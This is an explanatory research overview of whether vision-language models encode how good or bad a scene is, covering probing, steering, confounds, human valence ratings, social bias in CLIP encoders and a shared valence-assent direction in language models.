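# Do vision-language models internally represent how good or bad a scene is?

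## What it would mean for a model to represent a scene as good or bad

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes in pictures and text and responds in text, for example to caption a photograph or answer questions about a chart. The model turns each picture into a large set of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and search for patterns that track some property of the picture. This has clearly worked for plain facts, such as what kind of object a photograph shows. It is harder to find patterns that track how good or bad the scene is, partly because "good" and "bad" have several meanings that usually, but not always, agree.

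A model might compute one general quantity that drops for a car crash, a crying child and a burglary. It might instead compute separate quantities for unpleasantness, sadness, danger and wrongdoing, which are correlated only because bad things tend to occur together. The separate quantities might also share a component.

### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs whose design is public consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The image encoder turns each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of rope depends partly on what hangs from the rope. The model then averages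 neighbouring vectors, which shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. Each of these covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small but decisive detail may share one vector with its surroundings.

Image encoders usually learn from pictures with captions. Training pulls a picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors of other captions. The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, is closely related. Captions mention moods and disasters as well as objects, so the encoder's output could already contain some information about good and bad before the language model processes it.

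The projector converts the encoder's vectors to the width that the language model uses for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works on one vector per token. After projection, the picture is treated as 256 more tokens in the same sequence. According to *LatentLens* (2026), a projector consisting of a single linear map or a shallow network can be enough to turn a language model into a VLM, even when the language model's weights stay frozen.

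Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, write the rest of the computation as a running sum. Let $r^{(0)}$ be the sequence of text and picture vectors that enters the language model. Layer $l$ then updates it:

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention step, which moves information between token positions, and $f^{(l)}$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works at each position separately. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, $L$, a matrix $U$ converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, $z = U^{\top} r^{(L)}$. The model picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

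Designs differ in the details. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. It also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the language model's residual stream at the first three layers (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

Anyone looking for a good-bad signal therefore has to choose a layer and a position, and the choice can determine whether they find it. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a small open VLM from 2024, by setting the residual stream to zero at all picture positions, one layer at a time, and scoring the model's descriptions for coherence. In early layers this wrecked the descriptions. After layer 12 it made almost no difference, which suggests that attention had already copied what the model needed into the text positions. (Coherence is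 a loose measure, since a fluent description can still be wrong.) So a signal that is missing from the picture positions in late layers may still be present at the words of the question.

### Five things that "bad" can mean

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a building site. A man stands in the middle, smiling at the camera. A heavy crate hangs above him from a strap that has nearly torn through.

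*Evoked valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant people say a picture makes them feel. Valence is one axis of a model of emotion that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. It runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other axis, arousal, runs from calm to intense. Boredom and terror are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal. Pictures can also differ in valence but have similar arousal. *The Role of Emotional Landmarks on Topographical Memory* uses photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection with ratings from 1 to 9. Three of them (a beach, a skier, a sailing scene) have a mean valence of 8.02 and a mean arousal of 6.21. Three others (a mutilated face, a soldier, a dog) have a mean valence of 1.55 and nearly the same arousal, 6.82. The photograph of the man under the crate will alarm viewers who notice the strap and please some who do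 not.

*Depicted emotion* is the emotion that the people in the picture show, such as a man's happiness. Viewers' feelings only partly match those of the characters they watch. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging*, a review, cites an experiment in which viewers' ratings of their own experience shared 11% of their variance with how the characters felt, and 35% with how the characters felt for one another.

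*Danger* is the prospect that someone will come to harm. The danger in the photograph comes from how the crates, straps and smiling men are arranged and from what is about to happen, because each is harmless on its own.

*Moral wrongness* depends on whether somebody has done something blameworthy, which this photograph doesn't show. If the strap failed without warning, nobody is at fault. If the foreman saw the tear and sent the man to stand there anyway, the foreman did wrong, but the pixels could be the same in both cases. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem when they collected photographs of moral and immoral behaviour for *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. Marital infidelity is harder to show in a still picture than a punch, because the picture would have to convey who is married to whom.

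The *model's own preference* concerns the model rather than the scene. It is the pattern in the model's choices between pictures, tasks or outcomes, whether or not the model has feelings. A model might accurately represent that people find the building-site photograph alarming and still choose it over a photograph of an empty car park, perhaps because training rewarded it for pointing out hazards.

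Small changes to the photograph pull the first four senses apart:

| The photograph | Evoked valence | Depicted emotion | Danger | Moral wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He smiles; the strap is tearing | Negative, for viewers who notice | Positive | High | Unclear |
| He smiles; the strap is sound | Positive | Positive | Low | None |
| He looks terrified; the strap is sound | Negative | Negative | Low | None |
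| The strap is tearing; nobody is below | Near neutral | None shown | Low | Unclear |
| He smiles; a colleague is cutting the strap | Negative | Positive | High | High |

The table has no column for the model's preference because that has to be measured from the model's behaviour. The table also shows how an experiment can go wrong. If a researcher compares photographs showing an intact strap with photographs of sabotage, evoked valence, danger and wrongness all change together, so any difference in the activations could reflect any of them.

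Existing picture collections partly confound unpleasantness with wrongdoing, because the two overlap in life. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, people's morality and valence ratings of short episodes correlated strongly, but emotional, morally neutral episodes varied in valence while their morality ratings stayed almost flat. Careful selection can therefore separate the two. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* describes two sets of unpleasant pictures with equal arousal, one with moral transgressions (e.g. a drunk driver) and one without (e.g. an angry driver).

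The database of Crone and colleagues goes furthest in separating the senses of "good" and "bad". It contains 2,941 photographs and more than 820,000 ratings from 2,716 people, who scored valence ("unpleasant or negative" to "pleasant or positive"), arousal ("calming" to "exciting") and morality ("immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy") separately. They agreed most about valence, then morality, then arousal. Even so, much of the variation in individual ratings came from something other than the photograph. Ratings may vary because a picture is ambiguous (play-fighting could be assault), because a viewer has mixed feelings about it, or because viewers see the same thing but hold different values. The averages are reliable, with about 35 ratings each, but the raters were all American online workers or Australian students. A model whose good-bad score differs from the average on a divisive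 picture is not necessarily wrong.

### Reading a direction and changing it

Most of the research assumes that a property such as valence corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that activations shift one way along it for good scenes and the other way for bad ones. Write $h(x)$ for the activation vector that picture $x$ produces at a chosen layer and position, or on average over all picture positions. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference-of-means vector:

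$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \mu_{+} = \frac{1}{n_{+}} \sum_{x\ \text{good}} h(x), \qquad \mu_{-} = \frac{1}{n_{-}} \sum_{x\ \text{bad}} h(x)$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of good and bad pictures. The dot product $h(x) \cdot v$ then gives any new picture a score.

A linear probe gets its direction by training. For a yes-or-no label it computes

$$p(\text{good} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

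where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. To predict a rating such as 3.7 out of 5, one leaves out $\sigma$ and fits $w \cdot h(x) + b$ to the ratings. The weight vector $w$ is itself a direction, though not always the same one as $v$, because training can play down parts of the activation that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

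Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between a danger direction and a sadness direction, for example, would be far above chance, but the two directions would still be far from identical.

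Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. On raw photographs the leading component might well track brightness, so researchers usually apply PCA to differences between matched pairs. In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) told a VLM to describe the same picture once as an honest person and once as a dishonest one, subtracted the activations, and took the leading component as the honesty direction. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simpler method, the difference of means, gave the strongest results in six of the seven papers it compares, and that PCA tended to do worse.

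All of this only reads activations. Two further operations change them while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{ablate}} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}} \, v$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose good pictures average (3, 1) and bad ones (1, 1), so that $v$ = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4. A new picture at (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above the midpoint's score, so it counts as good. Steering with $\alpha$ = −1 moves it to (0.5, 4), where it scores 1 and counts as bad. Ablation moves it to (0, 4), where it scores 0. Ablation gives every other picture a score of 0 too, so later computation cannot use this direction to distinguish good pictures from bad ones. Neither steering nor ablation changes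 the second coordinate, which might stand for the colour of the sky.

The effects of steering a real model can be oddly natural. When Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT from "hay" towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales, the model described a picnic, keeping the scene outdoors.

### How a probe can learn the wrong thing

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 pleasant photographs and 1,000 unpleasant ones, and 800 of the pleasant ones show outdoor scenes while 800 of the unpleasant ones show indoor scenes. A probe that detects only whether a scene is outdoors, and labels outdoor scenes pleasant and indoor scenes unpleasant, would be right about 1,600 of the 2,000 photographs, or 80%. It would also score about 80% on new photographs from the same source, because they have the same bias. On a balanced set, with 500 photographs in each of the four combinations, it would be right about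 only 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%, which is chance.

The difference of means has the same weakness. If an outdoor setting adds a vector $o$ to the activations, the average over pleasant photographs contains $0.8\,o$ and the average over unpleasant ones contains $0.2\,o$, so their difference $v$ contains $0.6\,o$. In the balanced set, outdoor settings are equally common in both groups, so this term cancels.

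Confounds can also make two directions look related. If a danger direction and a sadness direction both come from collections with the 80/20 bias, both contain $0.6\,o$. If the rest of each vector is as long as this shared part, and the two remainders are orthogonal to $o$ and to each other, the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A reader could mistake that similarity for a shared representation of badness.

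Text probes have failed in this way. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well a person writes a foreign language lost their accuracy on new collections of texts, apparently because they had learned to detect the language and topic. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful in an independent set. The remedy is to separate the two properties in the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that some earlier probes for truth seemed to respond to whether the model was following its instructions, and that a probe trained on examples where truth and instructions conflict did much better.

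In pictures, such confounds could include brightness, colour, the presence of faces and the amount of red. Crone and colleagues found weak but significant links between visual features and some of their moral and emotional ratings. Arousal could also be a confound in any collection where the unpleasant pictures are violent and the pleasant ones are restful.

### Why readable does not mean used

Even a probe that is free of confounds can mislead, because it is something the researcher adds to the model. A successful probe shows that the property can be computed from the activations, but not that the model's own later layers compute it.

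*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the outputs of the image encoder and the projector in several VLMs, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the models' written answers. It also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, because a probe that succeeds even on those is memorising, and its accuracy is not evidence about the model. On dog breeds and bird species, the probes on LLaVA-NeXT averaged 90.2% at the encoder and 86.1% after the projector, while the model's written answers were right 24.5% of the time. Nearly all the information needed to answer was present in the model, but most of it did not reach the answer. LLaVA-NeXT is old by now, but the point that a model can encode information it doesn't report does not depend on the size of the gap in any one model.

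They also found the reverse pattern. On questions about where objects are in relation to each other, the probes on the encoder and projector did poorly and the written answers did better, so the later layers must compute something that a linear probe cannot pick up earlier. The man under the crate is in danger because of his position relative to the crate, so a failed probe at the encoder would not show that the whole model misses the danger.

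In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of methods for studying the internals of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. If ablating a direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction probably mattered. But a lack of change is weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. A readable signal is enough for an alarm that monitors a model's activations, but not for the claim that the model represents scenes as good or bad and acts on that representation.

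### What a general good-bad direction has to pass

These difficulties suggest five tests. A direction that passes only some of them may still be interesting, but it is narrower than a general signal for good and bad.

1. It has to work on held-out scenes, meaning pictures that played no part in building it. They should come from a different collection, since new pictures from the old one share its biases. It also matters what exactly carries over. A score can go on ranking bad scenes below good ones while the cut-off between them moves, and in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* a threshold from one dataset did not suit another.

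2. It has to survive control of confounds. The best material is pairs that differ in one respect only, such as the building site with a torn strap and with a sound one. Balanced sets come next, provided the researcher has thought of the right thing to balance.

3. It has to transfer between kinds of badness. A direction built from photographs of rotten food should also place car crashes, grief and theft on the bad side, and kindness on the good side. The pattern of failures is informative here. If the direction handles crashes and wounds but misses theft, it probably tracks physical threat. If it goes by the smile and rates the man under the crate as good, it tracks depicted emotion.

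4. It has to transfer between text and images, so that the photograph and the sentence "a man smiles under a crate that is about to fall" get similar scores. This is also a strong control, because a sentence has no brightness and no indoor lighting. There are reasons to expect success: when training leaves the language model frozen, the picture can only make use of what the model learned from text, and *LatentLens* finds that visual tokens in 15 VLMs resemble meaningful words in context at every stage of processing. There is also evidence against. Rajaram and colleagues built directions for object classes from text and added them at the picture positions of LLaVA-NeXT, where they steered the model no better than random vectors did. Directions built from pictures worked well. Their other analyses suggest that text and picture representations start out largely separate and come to share more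 in deeper layers, so a test at a single layer could miss the overlap.

5. It has to have a causal effect larger than that of random directions. Any sufficiently hard push on the activations will change the output somehow, so the comparison needs random vectors of the same length, a control that *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes. Steering towards "bad" should make the model describe the building site as more worrying, and ideally also change a decision for which nobody used the words "good" or "bad", such as whether to tell the man to move. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can disturb several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use. Strong steering can also just break the model. Rajaram and colleagues for that reason scored each steered answer twice, once for how far it had moved towards the target and once for whether it still made sense.

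## Predicting how pleasant a picture is from image-model features

Evoked valence is the easiest sense of "good" and "bad" to study, because researchers can ask people how a picture makes them feel and average the answers. They can then fit a linear probe to predict this average from a model's activations. Such probes work well even on networks trained only to name objects, so it is harder to say what we can conclude about a model from a working probe.

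### Rated pictures and an early emotion network

Much of this research uses a collection of 900 colour photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, which Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji (2016) gathered from online sources and described in *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)*. In an online study, 822 people each rated either the valence or the arousal of a quarter of the pictures on a seven-point scale, so every picture has about 100 ratings of each kind.

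In 2019, Philip Kragel and colleagues published EmoNet, an early attempt to predict such ratings. This neural network sorts images into 11 emotion categories, and they tested it on more than 25,000 images and films. Its output also predicted valence and arousal ratings for a separate set of pictures. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, Kragel and colleagues took this to mean that judgements of valence and arousal might emerge from more detailed emotion categories. But EmoNet was trained on emotion labels, so it couldn't show how much an image model learns about valence and arousal without them.

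### One regression on 180 models

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 image models, none of them trained on ratings of feeling. Of these, 72 had learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Another 22 were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from photographs without labels. A small group had learned from pictures with captions. The study used the OASIS ratings of valence and arousal, along with beauty ratings of the same pictures from another 751 people. It also used a second collection, the Vessel set of art, buildings, faces and landscapes, which has only beauty ratings.

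For every layer of every model, Conwell and colleagues recorded the activations for each picture. Where these were very long, they compressed them to 5,830 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between pictures. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If $P$ holds the features (one row per picture) and $y$ the average ratings, the weights are

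$$\hat{\beta} = (P^{\top}P + \lambda I)^{-1}P^{\top}y$$

With 5,830 features and only 899 training pictures, a regression without the penalty $\lambda$ could match every training rating exactly and still predict new ones badly. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 10,000 after tuning it on an older network that they left out of the main results. To test the probe, they held out one picture, fitted the weights on the rest, predicted the held-out picture's rating, and repeated this for every picture.

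The score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual ratings. Because averages from a limited number of raters contain some noise, they also computed the share of *explainable* variance that the probe captured:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r^{2}}{r_{\text{split}}^{2}}$$

Here $r_{\text{split}}$ measures how well the average ratings from one half of the raters match those from the other half. For valence it was 0.992, so almost all the variation in average ratings comes from differences between the pictures rather than from who rated them. The average object-recognition network reached $r$ = 0.663, and 0.663² / 0.992² is about 0.45.

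| Ratings | Average correlation | Share of explainable variance | People who matched the group average less well than the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS valence | 0.663 | 0.45 | 17% |
| OASIS arousal | 0.688 | 0.51 | 78% |
| OASIS beauty | 0.746 | 0.57 | 74% |
| Vessel beauty | 0.671 | 0.61 | 100% |

Averaged over all four sets of ratings, these models explained, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "a majority of variance" in what people feel (0.535). The best network trained without captions, a ConvNeXt trained on 14 million labelled pictures, reached 0.729. But the average network didn't explain a majority of the variance in valence, which is the closest of the three ratings to "good or bad" and was the hardest to predict. Most individual raters came closer to the group's average valence than the typical network did.

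Still, 0.45 is high for networks trained only to tell objects apart, and several comparisons help explain it. Every trained network predicted valence better than a copy of itself with random weights, so the information comes from learning and not just from the network's architecture. The best layers for valence were on average about 95% of the way through the network, where activations reflect what a picture shows more than its colours and edges. Choosing the best layer by the same score inflates the results a little, but this probably matters little because accuracy rose so steadily with depth. Among 24 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth, the two trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted valence best.

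Self-supervised networks, which are trained without object labels, predicted the ratings about as well as networks trained with labels, with average correlations of 0.688 and 0.685 across all the ratings. Conwell and colleagues point out that self-supervised networks may form their own categories, so the predictions could still depend on what kinds of things a picture contains.

The probes were less accurate for some subjects than others, and less accurate still when tested on a different collection of pictures. Averaged over the three OASIS ratings, correlations were highest for landscapes (0.756) and lowest for people (0.608), perhaps because the valence of a social interaction depends on who is doing what to whom. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a regression to the beauty ratings of OASIS landscapes, its predictions correlated at 0.45 with the beauty ratings of landscapes in the Vessel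 set, and the reverse test gave 0.47. When they fitted the regression to faces in the Vessel set and tested it on the OASIS pictures, the average correlation was only 0.055. These transfer tests used beauty ratings, so valence might transfer better.

### What captions add

The caption-trained models are the most relevant here because the image encoders in VLMs mostly learn from captions. The best CLIP encoder in the study captured 87.0% of the explainable variance, averaged over the four sets of ratings, compared with 72.9% for the best network trained without captions.

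CLIP's lead may come from language, or from its training set of 400 million pictures, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet's standard set. To separate these explanations, Conwell and colleagues compared nine models from Facebook, all trained on the same 15 million pictures. Three learned from the pictures alone, three by matching pictures to captions, and three from both methods. Caption matching beat learning from pictures alone by only 0.04 to 0.05 in two of the three model sizes, and made no clear difference in the third. Models trained with both methods did better than those trained with either one, beating caption matching by 0.12 in the largest size. OpenAI's CLIP scored another 0.12 higher, which suggests that its larger and more varied training set accounts for much of its lead.

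Another difficulty is that captions mention feelings as well as objects, so a model that learns to match a photograph with "a picture of a beautiful sunset" gets some training on affect. The description "never trained on affect" is therefore fair for the ImageNet networks, but not for CLIP, and probably not for the encoder of a typical VLM.

### Valence and arousal in pictures of places

A later dataset, EMOIS, leaves out one obvious source of emotional content, people. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected 1,544 photographs of places such as offices, cafés, shrines and derelict buildings, none containing people or text. Japanese adults rated the pictures on seven-point scales, with about 120 ratings per picture for valence and about 120 for arousal.

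Yonekura and colleagues took the 512-number vector that a CLIP encoder produces for each picture and fitted a form of ridge regression. They divided the pictures at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and did this 100 times. Some places appeared in more than one photograph, and they kept all photographs of the same place on the same side of the split, so that the probe couldn't score well by recognising a room it had already seen. They report $R^{2}$, the share of the variation in the test ratings that the predictions account for:

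| Image encoder | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on object labels | 0.707 | 0.679 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on object labels | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 0.865 | 0.807 |

An $R^{2}$ of 0.865 is high for a linear probe on a frozen encoder, but all the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. The researchers built that collection using search terms such as "derelict" and "green-view", so part of the score may come from detecting decay and greenery.

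Yonekura and colleagues also examined how ratings are arranged in CLIP's activation space, without fitting a probe. For each picture, they found the five most similar pictures by cosine similarity and averaged their ratings. This average correlated with the picture's own rating at 0.914 for valence and 0.799 for arousal. They also computed Moran's *I*, a statistic from geography that is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and approaches 1 when they have similar values. It was 0.826 for valence and 0.590 for arousal. Pictures of pleasant places are close to each other in this space, with a fairly smooth gradient towards unpleasant ones, while pictures of exciting places form several separate clusters.

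That pattern did not hold for OASIS. In a comparison with equal numbers of pictures from each set, Moran's *I* was higher for valence than for arousal in EMOIS (0.815 and 0.566) but lower for valence than for arousal in OASIS (0.700 and 0.740). Yonekura and colleagues suggest that arousal scored higher in OASIS because the set contains violent, sexual and threatening pictures, which are both highly arousing and easy to tell apart from the rest. They call this explanation speculative because the two sets also differ in their raters and in the spread of their ratings. Whether CLIP organises pictures more by valence or by arousal therefore depends on the pictures, and the EMOIS result does not establish a general order.

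### Whose pleasantness the predictions match

All the figures so far are for ratings averaged across people. When Conwell and colleagues refitted their probes to one OASIS rater at a time, the mean correlation for valence fell to 0.404. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since one person's ratings are noisier than an average and cover only a quarter of the pictures. But people whose ratings were further from the group's were harder to predict, even though everyone had rated about the same number of pictures.

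Complete VLMs show a similar pattern when they state their ratings in words. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, asked VLMs how strongly pictures would affect an average person. Across seven models, predicted valence correlated with human averages at 0.84 on the International Affective Picture System and 0.89 on a similar Polish collection. So information about valence reaches the written answer, which often didn't happen with dog breeds in the older models that Chandhok and colleagues tested. The correlation for arousal was much weaker, at 0.52 on both collections. The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. In a smaller trial with two of the models, adding a rater's age, sex and country to the prompt generally made the predictions slightly worse.

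In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 VLMs rate all 900 OASIS pictures four times, first with no age in the prompt and then as a young, middle-aged or older adult. With no age in the prompt, the median correlation with average human valence was 0.891. On average, 16 of the 17 models gave lower valence ratings when told to answer as an older adult than as a young adult.

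Among the actual OASIS raters, by contrast, the more pleasant a picture was overall, the more its rating rose with the rater's age. This correlation was so strong (0.897) that a model could appear to capture age differences merely by tracking pleasantness. Ridoy and colleagues therefore removed the part of the age difference that pleasantness predicts and tested whether the models predicted the rest. The correlations ranged from −0.030 to 0.093. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.6.

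The clearest failure involved 54 pictures, mostly nude or erotic, that OASIS marks as sensitive and that people on average found pleasant. When answering as older adults, the models rated these pictures 0.845 points lower than when answering as young adults, whereas actual older raters scored them 0.443 points higher than young raters did. Only 25 people aged 60 or over had rated valence, so the size of the human difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.86), but the differences for all 17 models fell below that interval. The models' wording suggests a stereotype, since 31.8% of the descriptions they wrote as an older adult referred to memory, compared with 3.7% of those they wrote as a young adult. Telling the models that the viewer was retired, without giving an age, produced a similar shift.

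Social bias can also enter through the people in the picture. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured how closely 131 CLIP-type models associate social groups with pleasantness. Their test takes the vector $w$ for a face or a name and compares it with a set $A$ of pleasant items and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones, using pictures from OASIS or rated words:

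$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

If every vector is first scaled to length 1, this equals $w \cdot (\mu_{A} - \mu_{B})$, the dot product with a difference-of-means vector. So the test builds a valence direction and measures where different groups of people fall along it.

Flowers score higher than insects along this direction, and musical instruments score higher than weapons, with gaps of more than one standard deviation. The direction also separates social groups, though less strongly. Across all models and tests, 79% of the differences had the same sign as those psychologists have found in people. For example, European American names or faces were closer to "pleasant" than African American ones. In tests comparing faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, however, the average differences for race and age were reversed. Training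 data was the strongest predictor of these associations, while model size and architecture made no significant difference. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce stronger associations.

A second study, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), examined three widely used encoders and found that, of six groups, Black women and Black men had the most negative associations and Asian women the most positive. For each photograph of a face, it then used the encoders to retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a list built around words rated for valence, such as "happy", and averaged the words' ratings. Faces nearer to "unpleasant" in the activation space retrieved sentences with more negative words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the association score and the search results had an average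 rank correlation of 0.83. Some of that agreement is built in, because both measures use similarities in the same space. But search is a normal use of these encoders, so the result shows that the associations affect what users would see.

These findings suggest that a score for how good or bad a scene is may not be neutral. If a valence direction from OASIS places some groups of people lower than others, the score for a street scene may depend partly on which groups the people in it belong to.

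### Does the network evaluate anything?

Features from networks that were never trained on affect can predict people's average pleasantness ratings, so predicting these ratings from a model's features is not enough to show that the model evaluates anything.

Suppose a network has just two features, one for how much a picture looks like a beach and the other for how much it looks like a wound, and neither represents how good or bad the scene is. A regression trained on human ratings will give the first feature a positive weight and the second a negative weight, and it will predict valence quite well. The information that beaches are pleasant and wounds are not comes from the raters and is stored in the regression's weights. With different labels, a regression on the same features could predict how much sunscreen the people in the picture need, but this wouldn't show that the network represents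 sunscreen.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* found units that respond to emotional pictures in every layer of an object-recognition network that had never trained on emotion, and none in a version with random weights. Amplifying these units improved the network's recognition of emotion more than amplifying random units did. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, but it shows only that the units are useful for recognizing emotion, a task the researchers added. Naming objects doesn't require a network to tell pleasant from unpleasant, so the experiment leaves open whether the network relied on anything like valence in its original task.

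The arrangement of EMOIS pictures in CLIP's space is stronger evidence that CLIP represents pleasantness, because nobody fitted weights to the ratings to produce it. But pleasant rooms could be close together because they are all tidy living rooms, and unpleasant ones because they are all ruins. Across all pairs of pictures, distance in CLIP's space had a rank correlation of only 0.339 with the difference in valence, so that distance mostly reflects other differences between the pictures.

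We would expect a probe on an encoder to succeed whether or not the VLM represents good and bad, so these results don't settle whether it does.

One reply is that a signal can be useful even if the network was never trained to evaluate anything. Flagging distressing pictures, for example, only requires predictions that stay accurate on new pictures. Predicted aesthetic scores are already used as rewards for image generators for the same reason. This is right, but it makes the quality of the ratings and the transfer to new material more important. A probe reproduces its raters' tastes and may fail on kinds of picture they never saw. It also reproduces their oversights. If most raters miss the torn strap at the building site, a probe that matches their average perfectly will score the photograph as pleasant.

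## One axis for "good", "true" and "yes" in language models

A language model can evaluate things, at least in the sense of answering whether something is good, while an image encoder only produces vectors. Since the language model computes a VLM's final answer, an image could activate any good-bad direction that the language model has already learned from text. Text-only experiments are therefore relevant to images. The main difficulty in those experiments, which also applies to images, is that a direction that seems to represent "good" may actually represent "yes".

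### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative, across a range of models. To test whether the direction has a causal role, they ablated it while the model classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. With a loss of that size, a model that was right 90% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, would fall to about 60%.

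The direction mattered at emotional words such as "awful", but the models also gathered sentiment at neutral tokens such as commas and names. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the total drop. A VLM might likewise store its verdict on a scene at a token unrelated to the crate or the strap.

Sentiment is still narrower than "good". A glowing review of a film about a massacre has positive sentiment, whatever the reviewer thinks of massacres.

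### An axis from a model's opinions

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) first tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in the other it gave a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

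Lu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and ran PCA on them separately for each of the 48 layers. They used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. PCA used no labels, but its first component increasingly matched the model's decision in deeper layers. To choose a layer, they compared the first component from the A-or-B format with the one from the ratings. The correlation between the two was highest at layer 28, at 0.761. At that layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations and had a correlation of 0.892 with the decision. No other component's correlation with the decision reached 0.3.

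Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this direction in other tasks. When it judged the sentiment of news headlines, steering towards "support" made its answers more positive. The effect on 0-to-9 ratings was as large for headlines as for the original value statements (regression slope 0.839 for both). In another task, the model saw a row of X's followed by two words and had to choose one. Steering towards "support" favoured the better word across 80 pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple".

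To compare the direction with valence, they had the model label words as positive or negative and took the first component of those activations as a valence axis. The words' scores on the two axes correlated at 0.964. They did the same for simple truths by asking the model whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong, and the correlation was 0.995. They named the direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seemed to cover both what is good and what is true.

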